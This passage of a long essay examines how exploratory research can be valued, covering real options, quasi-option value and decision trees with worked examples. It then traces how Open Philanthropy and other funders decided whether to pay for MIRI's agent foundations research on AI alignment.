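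A clear target does not show that a goal is worth its price, either. The European Commission's list of moonshots also includes CERN's Future Circular Collider. As an engineering project, it resembles Apollo, with one machine, one builder and an obvious test of whether it works. But its purpose is to find out what the universe is made of, and calling it a moonshot does not give taxpayers a reason to want to know that.

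## Can exploratory research be valued like a financial option?

Even when officials cannot name a mission that research would serve, they can argue that funding it gives them a choice. A small study may reveal an opportunity, and if it doesn't, they don't have to spend any more. Economists call such a choice a real option. *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018) traces the original definition to a 1977 paper by Myers, who used the term for any decision opportunity open to a company or an individual.

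Vonortas and Hertzfeld (1998), in *Research and development project selection in the public sector*, noted that administrators already defended long-term research in this way, and argued that economists were learning to calculate what the opportunities were worth. If they can do this for basic research, funders will be able to value it before anyone knows the results.

### The right to stop

Suppose a study costs 10 and interest can be ignored. The study has a 10 percent chance of revealing an application worth 400 and a 90 percent chance of revealing one worth 20. Developing either application costs another 100.

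A funder who commits to both stages now will spend 110 for an expected return of 58 (0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 20), an expected loss of 52. A funder who pays for the study first, and develops the application only if the news is good, gains 300 from development after good news and spends nothing more after bad news. The expected gain is therefore 20 (0.1 × 300 − 10). The second plan is worth 72 more because it avoids a 90% chance of losing 80 on development. The study would break even if the chance of good news were one in thirty, since 300 ÷ 30 = 10.

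Uncertainty makes the right to stop more valuable. If the application were certain to be worth 58, nobody would pay 100 to develop it, and the 10 spent on the study would be wasted. If instead there were a 10 percent chance of 580 and a 90 percent chance of nothing, the average would still be 58, but studying first would be worth 38 after subtracting the study's cost. A wider spread of outcomes raises the gain from a good result without raising the loss from a bad one, because the funder can stop after the study.

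The funder gets this benefit only if it stops after bad news, which is hard when scientists, universities and local politicians want the project to continue. If the funder in the first example goes ahead in about 28 percent of the cases where the news is bad, the extra losses cancel the whole gain of 20. The gain would also be lost if the study wrongly reported good news that often.

### Three ways to calculate the value

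The calculation above is a decision tree. The analyst lists what the study could find, gives each finding a probability and a value, and works back from the end of the tree to the start, choosing the best action at each branch. The method is easy to follow, but the analyst has to supply the probabilities.

Option pricing can avoid this. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose a share costs 60 today and will be worth either 120 or 30 in a year. Two options to buy at 75 will together be worth 90 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. An investor could get the same result by buying one share with 30 of their own money and 30 borrowed. Traders could make a certain profit from any difference in price, so the two options must also cost 30, or 15 each, whatever the chance that the share will rise.

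A binomial lattice repeats this step many times. The share moves up or down by a set factor at each step, and the analyst works backwards from the last date, checking at every point whether to use the option or keep it. The Black–Scholes formula gives the price when the steps become infinitely small and the owner can buy only on the final date:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

Here d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The other letters are the inputs:

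| Input | What stands for it in research | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Share price (S) | Value today of the possible application | Lattice, Black–Scholes |
| Strike price (K) | Cost of developing it | All three |
| Time to expiry (T) | How long the chance to develop it lasts | Lattice, Black–Scholes |
| Volatility (σ) | How widely its value may move in a year | Lattice, Black–Scholes |
| Interest rate (r) | The same, or a rate adjusted for risk | All three |
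| Possible findings, with their values and probabilities | The same | Decision tree |

### Which inputs fail

Of the inputs to an option's price, only the interest rate carries over easily to research. There is no share price, because nobody trades shares in the future uses of an unproved theorem. *Selective review of real R&D options literature* points out that research options are not commonly traded, are often hard to identify and may have few comparables. Without a traded asset, an investor cannot copy the option's payoff, so the argument that fixed its price at 15 no longer works and the analyst has to estimate the odds after all.

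An option's value depends heavily on volatility, which is normally estimated from past prices. A new line of research has no such prices. Suppose an application is worth 58 today and would cost 100 to develop, with five years to decide and no interest. By the Black–Scholes formula, the right to develop it is worth about 2 if volatility is 20 percent a year, 11 if it is 40 percent and 30 if it is 80 percent. A study that costs 10 and secures this right would be worth much less than its cost at 20 percent volatility and about three times its cost at 80 percent.

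The volatility of research returns may have no stable value. In *Economic returns of research*, Sornette and Zajdenweber argue that these returns are so skewed that their variance is infinite, so estimates of volatility tend to keep growing as more data come in. They could not measure the returns to research directly, so they used box-office receipts. In 1993 *Jurassic Park* took more than $868 million, almost forty times as much as the film ranked 100th. Films are weak evidence about science, but a formula that assumes moderate swings is a poor fit for research in which a few huge successes pay for everything else. Sornette and Zajdenweber think such research is less like a stock option than like disaster insurance, with rare, huge gains in place of rare, huge losses.

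The remaining inputs are problematic too. The strike price is the cost of developing something that nobody has thought of yet. The time to expiry is equally unclear, because a theorem stays true forever but a rival or a deadline may end the chance to profit from it. The formula also assumes that share prices move randomly, whereas Angelis argues in *An option model for R&D valuation* that changes in value caused by research are not entirely random, because researchers are trying to push the value up.

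A decision tree doesn't need a market, but it still needs a list of outcomes. For the transistor, that list would have omitted the kind of amplifier the Bell group found. Even when people can name the outcomes, the probabilities may be badly wrong. Sornette and Zajdenweber describe how J. G. Bednorz and K. A. Müller discovered a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a record 33 degrees above absolute zero. Other researchers then found materials that reached 135 degrees. Sornette and Zajdenweber present this as a case where it was worthwhile to keep an option open in an apparent dead end. But renowned scientists had thought such a breakthrough very unlikely, and an agency drawing up a decision tree would have asked them for the probability.

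### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow, who developed the market-failure argument, also helped develop quasi-option value, an idea with a confusingly similar name. It is the extra value of waiting for information before making an irreversible decision. The idea came from studies of such decisions by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and by Claude Henry in the same year.

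The standard example is a forest whose owner wants to turn it into farmland. Suppose the farmland is worth 100 if the owner clears the trees now and 90 if they wait a year. The forest has a 30 percent chance of being worth 200, perhaps because it contains a valuable plant, and a 70 percent chance of being worth 20. Its average value is 74, so the owner would clear it now on an ordinary comparison. But if the owner will know the forest's value in a year, they can wait and clear it only if it is worth 20. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 90, or 123.

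Economists disagree about which part of this gain to call the quasi-option value, though the owner should wait under either definition. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the better immediate choice from the value of waiting and learning, which gives 23. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, instead subtracts the value of waiting without learning, which gives 33, and treats the 23 as the option value of the finance literature. The difference of 10 is what the farmland loses through the delay.

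The forest's owner learns by waiting, whereas a research funder learns only by spending. Quasi-option value can therefore count against research, especially an expensive facility. A government that builds a collider commits most of the money before it has any results, which makes the decision more like clearing the forest than like paying for a small study. The government has a reason to wait if cheaper magnets or results from another machine might soon change the case for building it.

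Florio and colleagues use the same term in a third sense in their guide to valuing research facilities, to mean the value of uses that a discovery may have but that nobody can yet identify. They note that this reverses the usual effect, because the chance of learning something makes a risky project more attractive. They recommend entering the value as zero, as they did for the LHC, unless the analyst can confidently predict the applications. They compare this to planning a new road, which may change a region's culture and economy in ways that planners also leave out.

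Entering zero for the value of unknown uses is sensible if a project's other benefits already exceed its costs, since unknown uses would probably only strengthen the case. Zero is much less sensible as an estimate, because Florio and colleagues themselves expect the value to be positive in most cases, though they allow that some knowledge may do harm. A study in number theory has almost no other practical benefits, so under this rule it will look like a waste of money unless people value the knowledge for its own sake. The OECD leaves quasi-option value out of the sum for a different reason. Quasi-option value measures the gain from making decisions in a better order, so an analyst who has compared every order has already counted it.

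### Uses in public research

Energy research has been the most natural public use of option valuation so far. In *Real Options Valuation of US Federal Renewable Energy Research*, Siddiqui, Marnay and Wiser (2005) reviewed the methods of the US Department of Energy, which was then spending about $250 million a year on renewable energy technology. They report that in 2003 Davis and Owens valued the programme at minus $35.3 billion using conventional forecasts of energy costs. The expected benefit rose considerably when Davis and Owens allowed for uncertain fuel prices, technical failure and the freedom to adjust spending. Cheap renewable energy works like insurance because it is worth most if fossil fuels become expensive.

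Energy suits the method because fuel prices have a long record and the technology has a known use. Even so, Siddiqui and colleagues thought the department and the White House budget office were unlikely to quickly adopt an "opaque and complex" model. They built a simpler lattice that left out technical risk, and they called its limitations severe. They also repeated the National Research Council's distinction between "options benefits", which come from being ready for unexpected conditions, and "knowledge benefits", which include academic results and spinoffs. Most of what people hope for from pure science belongs in the second group, which the lattice did not try to value.

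Linquiti (2015), in *Public Sector R&D Valuation*, applied real options to the department's projects on energy use in the chemicals industry and found that they materially changed the values. That alone doesn't show the new values were better. Nobody has to use an option, so adding one to a calculation can raise the result but never lower it. This gives an agency defending its budget a reason to like the method.

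NASA has a harder problem, because many of its technologies serve missions whose final product is a scientific discovery. *NASA technology assessment using real options valuation* (Shishko, Ebbeler and Fox, 2004) nevertheless offers a procedure for calculating each technology's option value. *A Real Options Approach to Project Selection* (Belz, Eckhause and colleagues, 2021) avoids prices altogether. It studies NASA's two-stage grants to small businesses. From 2011, the first stage provided up to $125,000 for six months, and the second provided up to $750,000 over two years for the projects that NASA chose to continue. The paper's model scores projects mainly by "technology readiness", a scale from 1 for initial basic research to 9 for technology ready to operate.

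This is a reasonable way to run a programme that exists to produce working technology, but it would be bad for choosing basic research, because a project that transformed a science without moving towards a product would score almost nothing. Unlike the holder of a true option, NASA has to spend its whole allocation each year, so it can drop a weak project but cannot keep the money until better ones appear.

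In *'Real options' framework to assess public research investments*, Vonortas and Desai (2007) proposed treating a research strategy as a chain of options, in which funding each stage buys the right to begin the next. They wrote that the method could "in principle" cover longer-term, more basic research. But the examples from energy and NASA's small-business programme mostly concern technology with a known purpose, where an official can at least describe what success would look like.

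### A guess inside a formula

Critics can fairly object that for basic research the method turns a guess into a precise number. The worked example needs only a one in thirty chance of good news to justify the study. If the application were worth 10,100 instead of 400, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough, so an advocate who is free to guess the application's value can justify almost any study.

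Analysts could test such guesses by varying them, but they seldom do so thoroughly. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers and found that 66 percent changed one input at a time, while only four used methods that explore all the inputs together. They had searched for papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis, so the rest of the field may well be worse. Changing one input at a time can miss a loss that appears only when two inputs change together. In the worked example, halving the chance of good news leaves the study worth 5, and halving the prize to 200 leaves it breaking even, but halving both produces a loss of 5.

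Defenders reply that the method is useful even when nobody trusts the value it produces, because funders who use it learn to proceed in stages, decide in advance when to stop, and back many projects. Belz and colleagues cite research that found results generally improve when funders release money in stages, drop weak projects, and support a broad range of projects. Linquiti's *Recommendations for Public Sector R&D Managers* advises officials never to value a project in isolation.

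The worked example supports this advice. Two independent studies of that kind are worth 40 if the funder can decide on each application separately, but only 25.6 if it has to develop both or neither, because it will sometimes develop a bad result along with a good one. So a funder should prefer several projects that it can stop individually to a single large programme. This conclusion holds for a wide range of numbers, and a funder can reach it with a decision tree and some arithmetic, without the Black–Scholes formula.

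Staging and breadth suit basic research because a funder can start with a small grant and support many lines of work without predicting where any of them will lead. Stopping rules are harder to apply. In the example, the study ends by revealing what the application is worth, so the funder knows what to do. Most basic research ends with a finding whose uses are still unknown, and a mathematician who has proved nothing after five years may be stuck or may be close. A funder can still limit time or money, but reaching the limit doesn't show that a project is unpromising, so the funder will stop some projects that it would have continued with better information.

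## How have funders decided whether to pay for agent foundations research?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what reasoning, goals and decisions are in any agent, human or machine. Its researchers hope it will help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. For years, the main organization doing this research was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which published the reasons for its grants in unusual detail.

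### How sure should you be of a fact you haven't proved?

Suppose someone shows you a 100-digit number and asks whether it is prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is. You notice that it ends in 7, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and the chance rises to about one in 92. You add up the digits and find that 3 doesn't divide it either, which raises the chance to about one in 61. Then you run a full test on a computer and learn the answer.

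This reasoning is sensible, but standard probability theory doesn't allow it, because the theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it already believes. Whether the number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts those rules should have been certain of the answer from the start. The question of what a reasoner should believe when it hasn't had time to work out the answer is called logical uncertainty.

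In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a partial answer, which they called logical induction. They imagined a market where each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the statement. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For instance, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of a bet that some distant digit is a 7 should settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer could calculate such prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

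Logical uncertainty was one of several problems in MIRI's first research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The others included how a system should reason about a world it is part of, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself.

### MIRI's case for starting with theory

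MIRI (2015) chose its problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to pursue one goal, filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

Researchers did know, in principle, how to make a machine maximise a score. It could try every possible model of whatever produces the score, keep those that fit its observations, and pick the actions that those models predict will score highest. It would never have to look inside the models. But diamonds are not a score, so a diamond-making machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and keep the same goal after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles.

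MIRI compared this work with the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching all possible continuations. The computer Deep Blue first won a game against the world champion 46 years later. Its designers relied on Shannon's concepts, although it didn't search every continuation. MIRI also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before modern computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who made probability theory mathematically rigorous.

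In its *2018 Update*, MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which it described as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, a child may reason that 8 plus infinity is infinity, subtract infinity from both sides, and conclude that 8 is zero. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets removed that confusion, and people much less gifted than Cantor can now learn it. MIRI thought people were still as confused about terms like "optimisation" as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

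Deconfusion research is hard to justify to funders. MIRI said that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. The result mattered because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. MIRI also decided in 2018 to keep most new results private, partly because they might help people build more powerful AI. It acknowledged that this would make it harder for donors to tell whether its work deserved support.

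MIRI could not predict its own progress well either. According to *2018 research plans and predictions*, in 2016 it expected little progress on the problem of trusting a more capable successor and significant progress on teaching values to machines and making them tolerate errors, but the opposite happened.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging this work, so in 2016 it organised a review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

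Open Philanthropy says that two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The remaining result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a member of the foundation's staff, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

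They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although the reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. Comparing that spending with these results is a little harsh, because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and MIRI had also done other work.

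The advisers were also negative, though more tentatively, about the research's relevance. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced AI capable of transforming society within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so this least hopeful case now looks like the relevant one. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic of the four, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well.

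MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If that was true, the bad reviews are only weak evidence that the research was poor. For example, if good research of this kind gets a bad review 70 percent of the time and poor research gets one 90 percent of the time, a funder who gave the research a 50 percent chance of being good should lower that only to about 44 percent after a bad review. But the funder would still have little evidence that the research was good.

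Nate Soares, MIRI's director, took the criticism well. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' points generally reasonable but noted that two of the papers they had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction, which the reviewers could not have known.

### Why it paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because it had doubts about the research. The staff thought they could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude.

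Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons had little to do with the quality of the five results. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did, and had inspired other researchers. It might do better with a new agenda on machine learning. Few people worked in the field full-time, and it would benefit from people who thought differently. MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the foundation wanted to compensate them for it.

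The reason that applies most directly to agent foundations was that the foundation's review might have misjudged MIRI's work, which few people were clearly qualified to evaluate. If it had, the grant could be very valuable, because ordinary funders were unlikely to support such research.

This reasoning follows what Open Philanthropy calls "hits-based giving". Its director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in 2016 that the foundation would support projects more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally good because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as the Rockefeller Foundation's work on crops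 and Katharine McCormick's funding of the birth control pill may have done.

Karnofsky concluded that a foundation looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also thought it should accept some risk of being in an intellectual bubble, since its best ideas may come from people who already share its views. He knew that such a foundation would often look overconfident and would sometimes be overconfident. As safeguards, he wanted staff to understand each subject deeply, look for the best counterarguments and consider how much damage a project could do.

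The doctrine of hits-based giving explains why bad reviews didn't rule out a grant, but it could also be used to justify almost any grant. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Peter Wildeford, December 2016) proposed a check, offering $1,500 to anyone who would study how often such grants succeed. Such a study would avoid the problem with Karnofsky's examples, which are all successes, but it would have to cover a great many grants if hits are as rare as he expected.

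The foundation has since tightened its criteria. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still accepts a high risk of failure, but says the staff's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It also says the foundation tries to fund only people with "clear goals and legible outputs", and turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. Malaria research can meet these criteria even if it is likely to fail, but a project meant to make its researchers less confused would have more difficulty.

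### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of the central part of MIRI's agenda. He had found it hard to get a clear statement of why MIRI thought the work so important, so he wrote the best case he could:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and past some point people may be unable to intervene.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
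3. Even small mistakes could be catastrophic.
4. So people should understand reasoning and decision-making deeply before they build such a system.

Dewey described the research as a "basic science" approach to understanding AI. He thought basic science had an outstanding record of uncovering important truths that nobody could have predicted, citing Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing. He also agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but disagreed about whether better ones would help.

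His first doubt was that the theory would not apply to real AI systems. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a problem in one. The best-known description, AIXI, is a formula for a perfect learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him AIXI had inspired them, but that is a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

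Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers were enthusiastic. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unusual style, which could have put people off, but the reviewers had described the papers accurately. Other MIRI ideas, such as how to build a machine that lets people correct it, had also attracted prominent supporters. Dewey acknowledged one counterexample, which was that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on the philosophy of decision-making, though he was fairly sure it was a significant advance.

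Because of these two doubts, he thought there was about a 20 percent chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and little other alignment work took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent after considering other approaches. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and if that worked, there would be little need for MIRI's theory.

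Dewey's 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe assumes that the research has already matured, so the chance that a grant would prevent one is lower. If the research had a one in five chance of maturing, the chance that it would both mature and help would be 2 percent, and any single grant would be responsible for only part of that. But Dewey thought few other funders would pay for this work, so a grant was more likely to make a difference. He wanted to support enough of it to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about helping it grow.

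Soares replied that Dewey had summarised the case decently, but he changed the third step. He meant that choices which look minor early in a design can make the finished system very hard to align. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start, and that decision was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares didn't think every small mistake would be catastrophic, or that an AI system's code had to be free of bugs.

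Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory helps, because it mostly combined ideas that researchers were already using. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He said MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world has to deal with facts it hasn't had time to work out.

That is true of any reasoner, but it doesn't follow that engineers need a theory of it. People handled uncertainty for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the laws of probability. The example from C also concerns a choice that programmers made deliberately. In deep learning, engineers choose the network and its training, but nobody writes the rules by which it reasons, so there are fewer obvious places to use a theory of good reasoning in the design. MIRI knew this, which is partly why it hoped people would build advanced AI by a more transparent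 method.

### One good review and a much larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount it had declined to give the year before. It said the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. The foundation was still sceptical, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

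One reader's enthusiasm had outweighed the others' doubts, as with Kratsios's "golden ticket". This makes sense for a foundation seeking rare successes, because a panel's average opinion tends to exclude unusual ideas. But a funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. If each of a dozen qualified readers independently had a 10 percent chance of loving a worthless paper, the chance that at least one would love it is about 72 percent. The foundation's defence is that it had previously looked for an enthusiast with the same combination of reputation and interest in AI safety, and found nobody comparably excited.

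Later grants were larger per year, and the published reasons for them were shorter. Open Philanthropy (2019) gave MIRI $2.65 million over two years. In 2020 it gave $7.7 million, also over two years, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. The 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant covered roughly 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget. Open Philanthropy said that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that it had set the amount by combining a committee's judgments. Its four grants to MIRI totaled about $14.6 million.

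All the grants in that total were for MIRI's general support, so it doesn't show how much the foundation was willing to pay for agent foundations. From 2017, MIRI's main effort was a different, mostly secret programme that used software experiments to pursue the same kind of understanding. The foundation was backing a group of people, as Polanyi would have advised, at least as much as a field.

### MIRI changes course

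In December 2020 Soares wrote that the secret programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan while continuing to support agent foundations on a small scale.

In 2023 MIRI decided to put policy and public communication first. It explained in early 2024 that its leaders thought technical research, including MIRI's own, was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AI matching human abilities was nine years away. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. One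 staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented publicly, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning.

MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, and MIRI said its members would continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, a former member, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

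The field lost its main institution because the people who believed in it most had changed their minds about how much time was left. They still thought their questions were important, but research that may need decades, however good it is, is hard to justify to someone who expects to have nine years.

### Who pays now?

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's old funder, still accepts proposals for agent foundations research but discourages them. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for proposals in technical AI safety, listed 21 research areas, one of which included foundational work on agency and intelligence. The *TAIS RFP* set "a high bar" for that area and encouraged applicants with more than one idea to choose something else, because the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and because the foundation might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless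 ones.

The second reason reverses the foundation's thinking in 2016, when doubts about its own judgment were a reason to give MIRI some money in case the reviewers were wrong. By 2025, similar doubts had become a reason for caution. Both responses can be reasonable. When few people work on a problem, a funder can afford to support the only group with an unusual approach, but a funder choosing among 21 areas has more to lose by backing work it can't assess.

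Open Philanthropy still welcomed other theoretical research. In the same call, it invited mathematical work on why neural networks generalise as they do, and one of its favourite topics for theorists was how to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing. Researchers can check answers to both questions against real networks. For work on agency, it also preferred proposals with some connection to experiments.

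Individual donors have filled a little of the gap. Manifund, a charity platform, gives "regrantors" budgets to spend as they think best. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the regrantor Ryan Kidd explains why he gave $25,000 in 2024 to PIBBSS, a group that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. He thought its "blue sky" research had a low chance of success but might be critical if more practical methods failed. He also said that large funders had been moving away from agent foundations. Kidd gave the smallest amount the project would accept, partly because the group already had other funding. He admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate such research and would rather defer to experts.

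Even this group wanted to get closer to experiments. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded it, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its results in the first two years. She had seen many appealing theories come to nothing because the people developing them could not tell whether they were making progress. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked whether a programme that demanded quick feedback from existing systems would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon. Lucas Teixeira, the group's research director, thought it would. He has a point about Carnot, who was studying steam engines, and Shannon, who worked for a telephone company, but neither needed an experiment to complete his theory.

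British public money supports some related research. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project invited proposals from machine learning and from theoretical fields such as computational complexity and game theory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme aimed at mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do, and Ammann left her group to work on it. The funder has named a practical goal for each programme, so both are closer to missions than to curiosity-driven research. A theorist can apply, but a proposal on logical uncertainty would have to compete with others that serve the goal more directly.

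### What has the research produced?

Logical induction is still the best-known result. MIRI's researchers also developed theories of how to make decisions that others can predict, and showed how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even when each would gain by cheating. Since then, Garrabrant has devised a way to infer from probabilities which events come first, without choosing in advance which variables matter. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on how to reason when every hypothesis you can consider leaves something out.

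Opinions differ on how much agent foundations research has achieved. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency among people who work on AI. That claim is about influence on other researchers, and it comes from someone with an interest in the answer. The online note *Deconfusion*, which is sympathetic to the field, says the field's search for the right formal concepts "hasn't succeeded yet". There is still no well-known case of engineers using one of the field's theories to make a working AI system safer.

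The most promising link to real systems came from a different kind of theory, a branch of physics called computational mechanics. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist whom Ammann's group supported, used it to work out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of as it read a sequence of symbols. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained small networks of the type used in language models and found the pattern the theory predicted in their internal activity. This showed that researchers could test the theory on a neural network. The result is a good argument for funding exploratory theory from outside the mainstream, but a weaker one for funding MIRI's own agenda, because Shai's methods came from physics.

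## Do the defences of basic science extend to foundational alignment research?

Agent foundations has a practical purpose, to help make advanced AI safe, so by the OECD's definitions it isn't pure basic research. Its supporters often defend it as if it were. Dewey, for example, cited Faraday and Maxwell. People use the same arguments for ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand completely how a trained neural network works by studying its internals. Researchers in both fields seek a general understanding first and hope that safety will follow.

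### Would AI companies pay for it anyway?

The market-failure argument applies to research that is worth funding for society as a whole but not for any single firm. It doesn't cover some alignment research, because companies can profit from it. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, points out that many businesses avoid AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully limit its behaviour. A company that understood its models better could sell to those businesses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both pay for interpretability teams.

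A theory of ideal reasoning does not open such a market. If it worked, every AI developer could use it, including those that had not helped fund it. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and everyone else would bear the rest of the harm. Agent foundations therefore fits the market-failure argument better than much ordinary basic research does.

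The British government already funds some theoretical work closer to existing systems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project, invites work on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new settings, because a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere.

But companies would also refuse to fund agent foundations if it were a waste of money, so their refusal gives a public funder no reason to choose it over other safety research that companies neglect.

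### Surprises that count in only one field

A defender of basic science can count a success in any field. Riemann's geometry would have been a good investment whether it had helped physicists, mapmakers or film animators. If a new theorem has an independent 1 percent chance of proving useful in each of 50 fields, it has about a 40 percent chance of being useful in at least one of them. A funder who cares only about AI safety has to judge the same theorem by its 1 percent chance of being useful there.

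Agent foundations may well have uses besides safety. Logical induction, for example, could interest philosophers even if no engineer ever needs it. But supporters of agent foundations ask for money on the grounds of safety, and most of the results hoped for in *My research agenda in agent foundations* are about safety. They include a way to tell whether a machine learning system contains an agent, and a theory of how to confine a powerful system's effects to a limited domain.

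In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would focus on more practical work. One researcher objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, appealing to basic science's record of unexpected payoffs. The researcher argued that nobody can explain in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. In the researcher's view, Newton and Darwin could not have done so, especially before they had their theories, and they would have fared worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

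This is a fair warning about asking for detailed plans, but nobody needed Newton's mechanics for a particular purpose by a particular date. The example also leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity and found nothing important. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that some researchers should do it. The team objects that too many already do, because they enjoy it, and that recognising a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

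A funder hoping for more surprises like Adam Shai's, which came from physics, should support people from several fields, including agent foundations.

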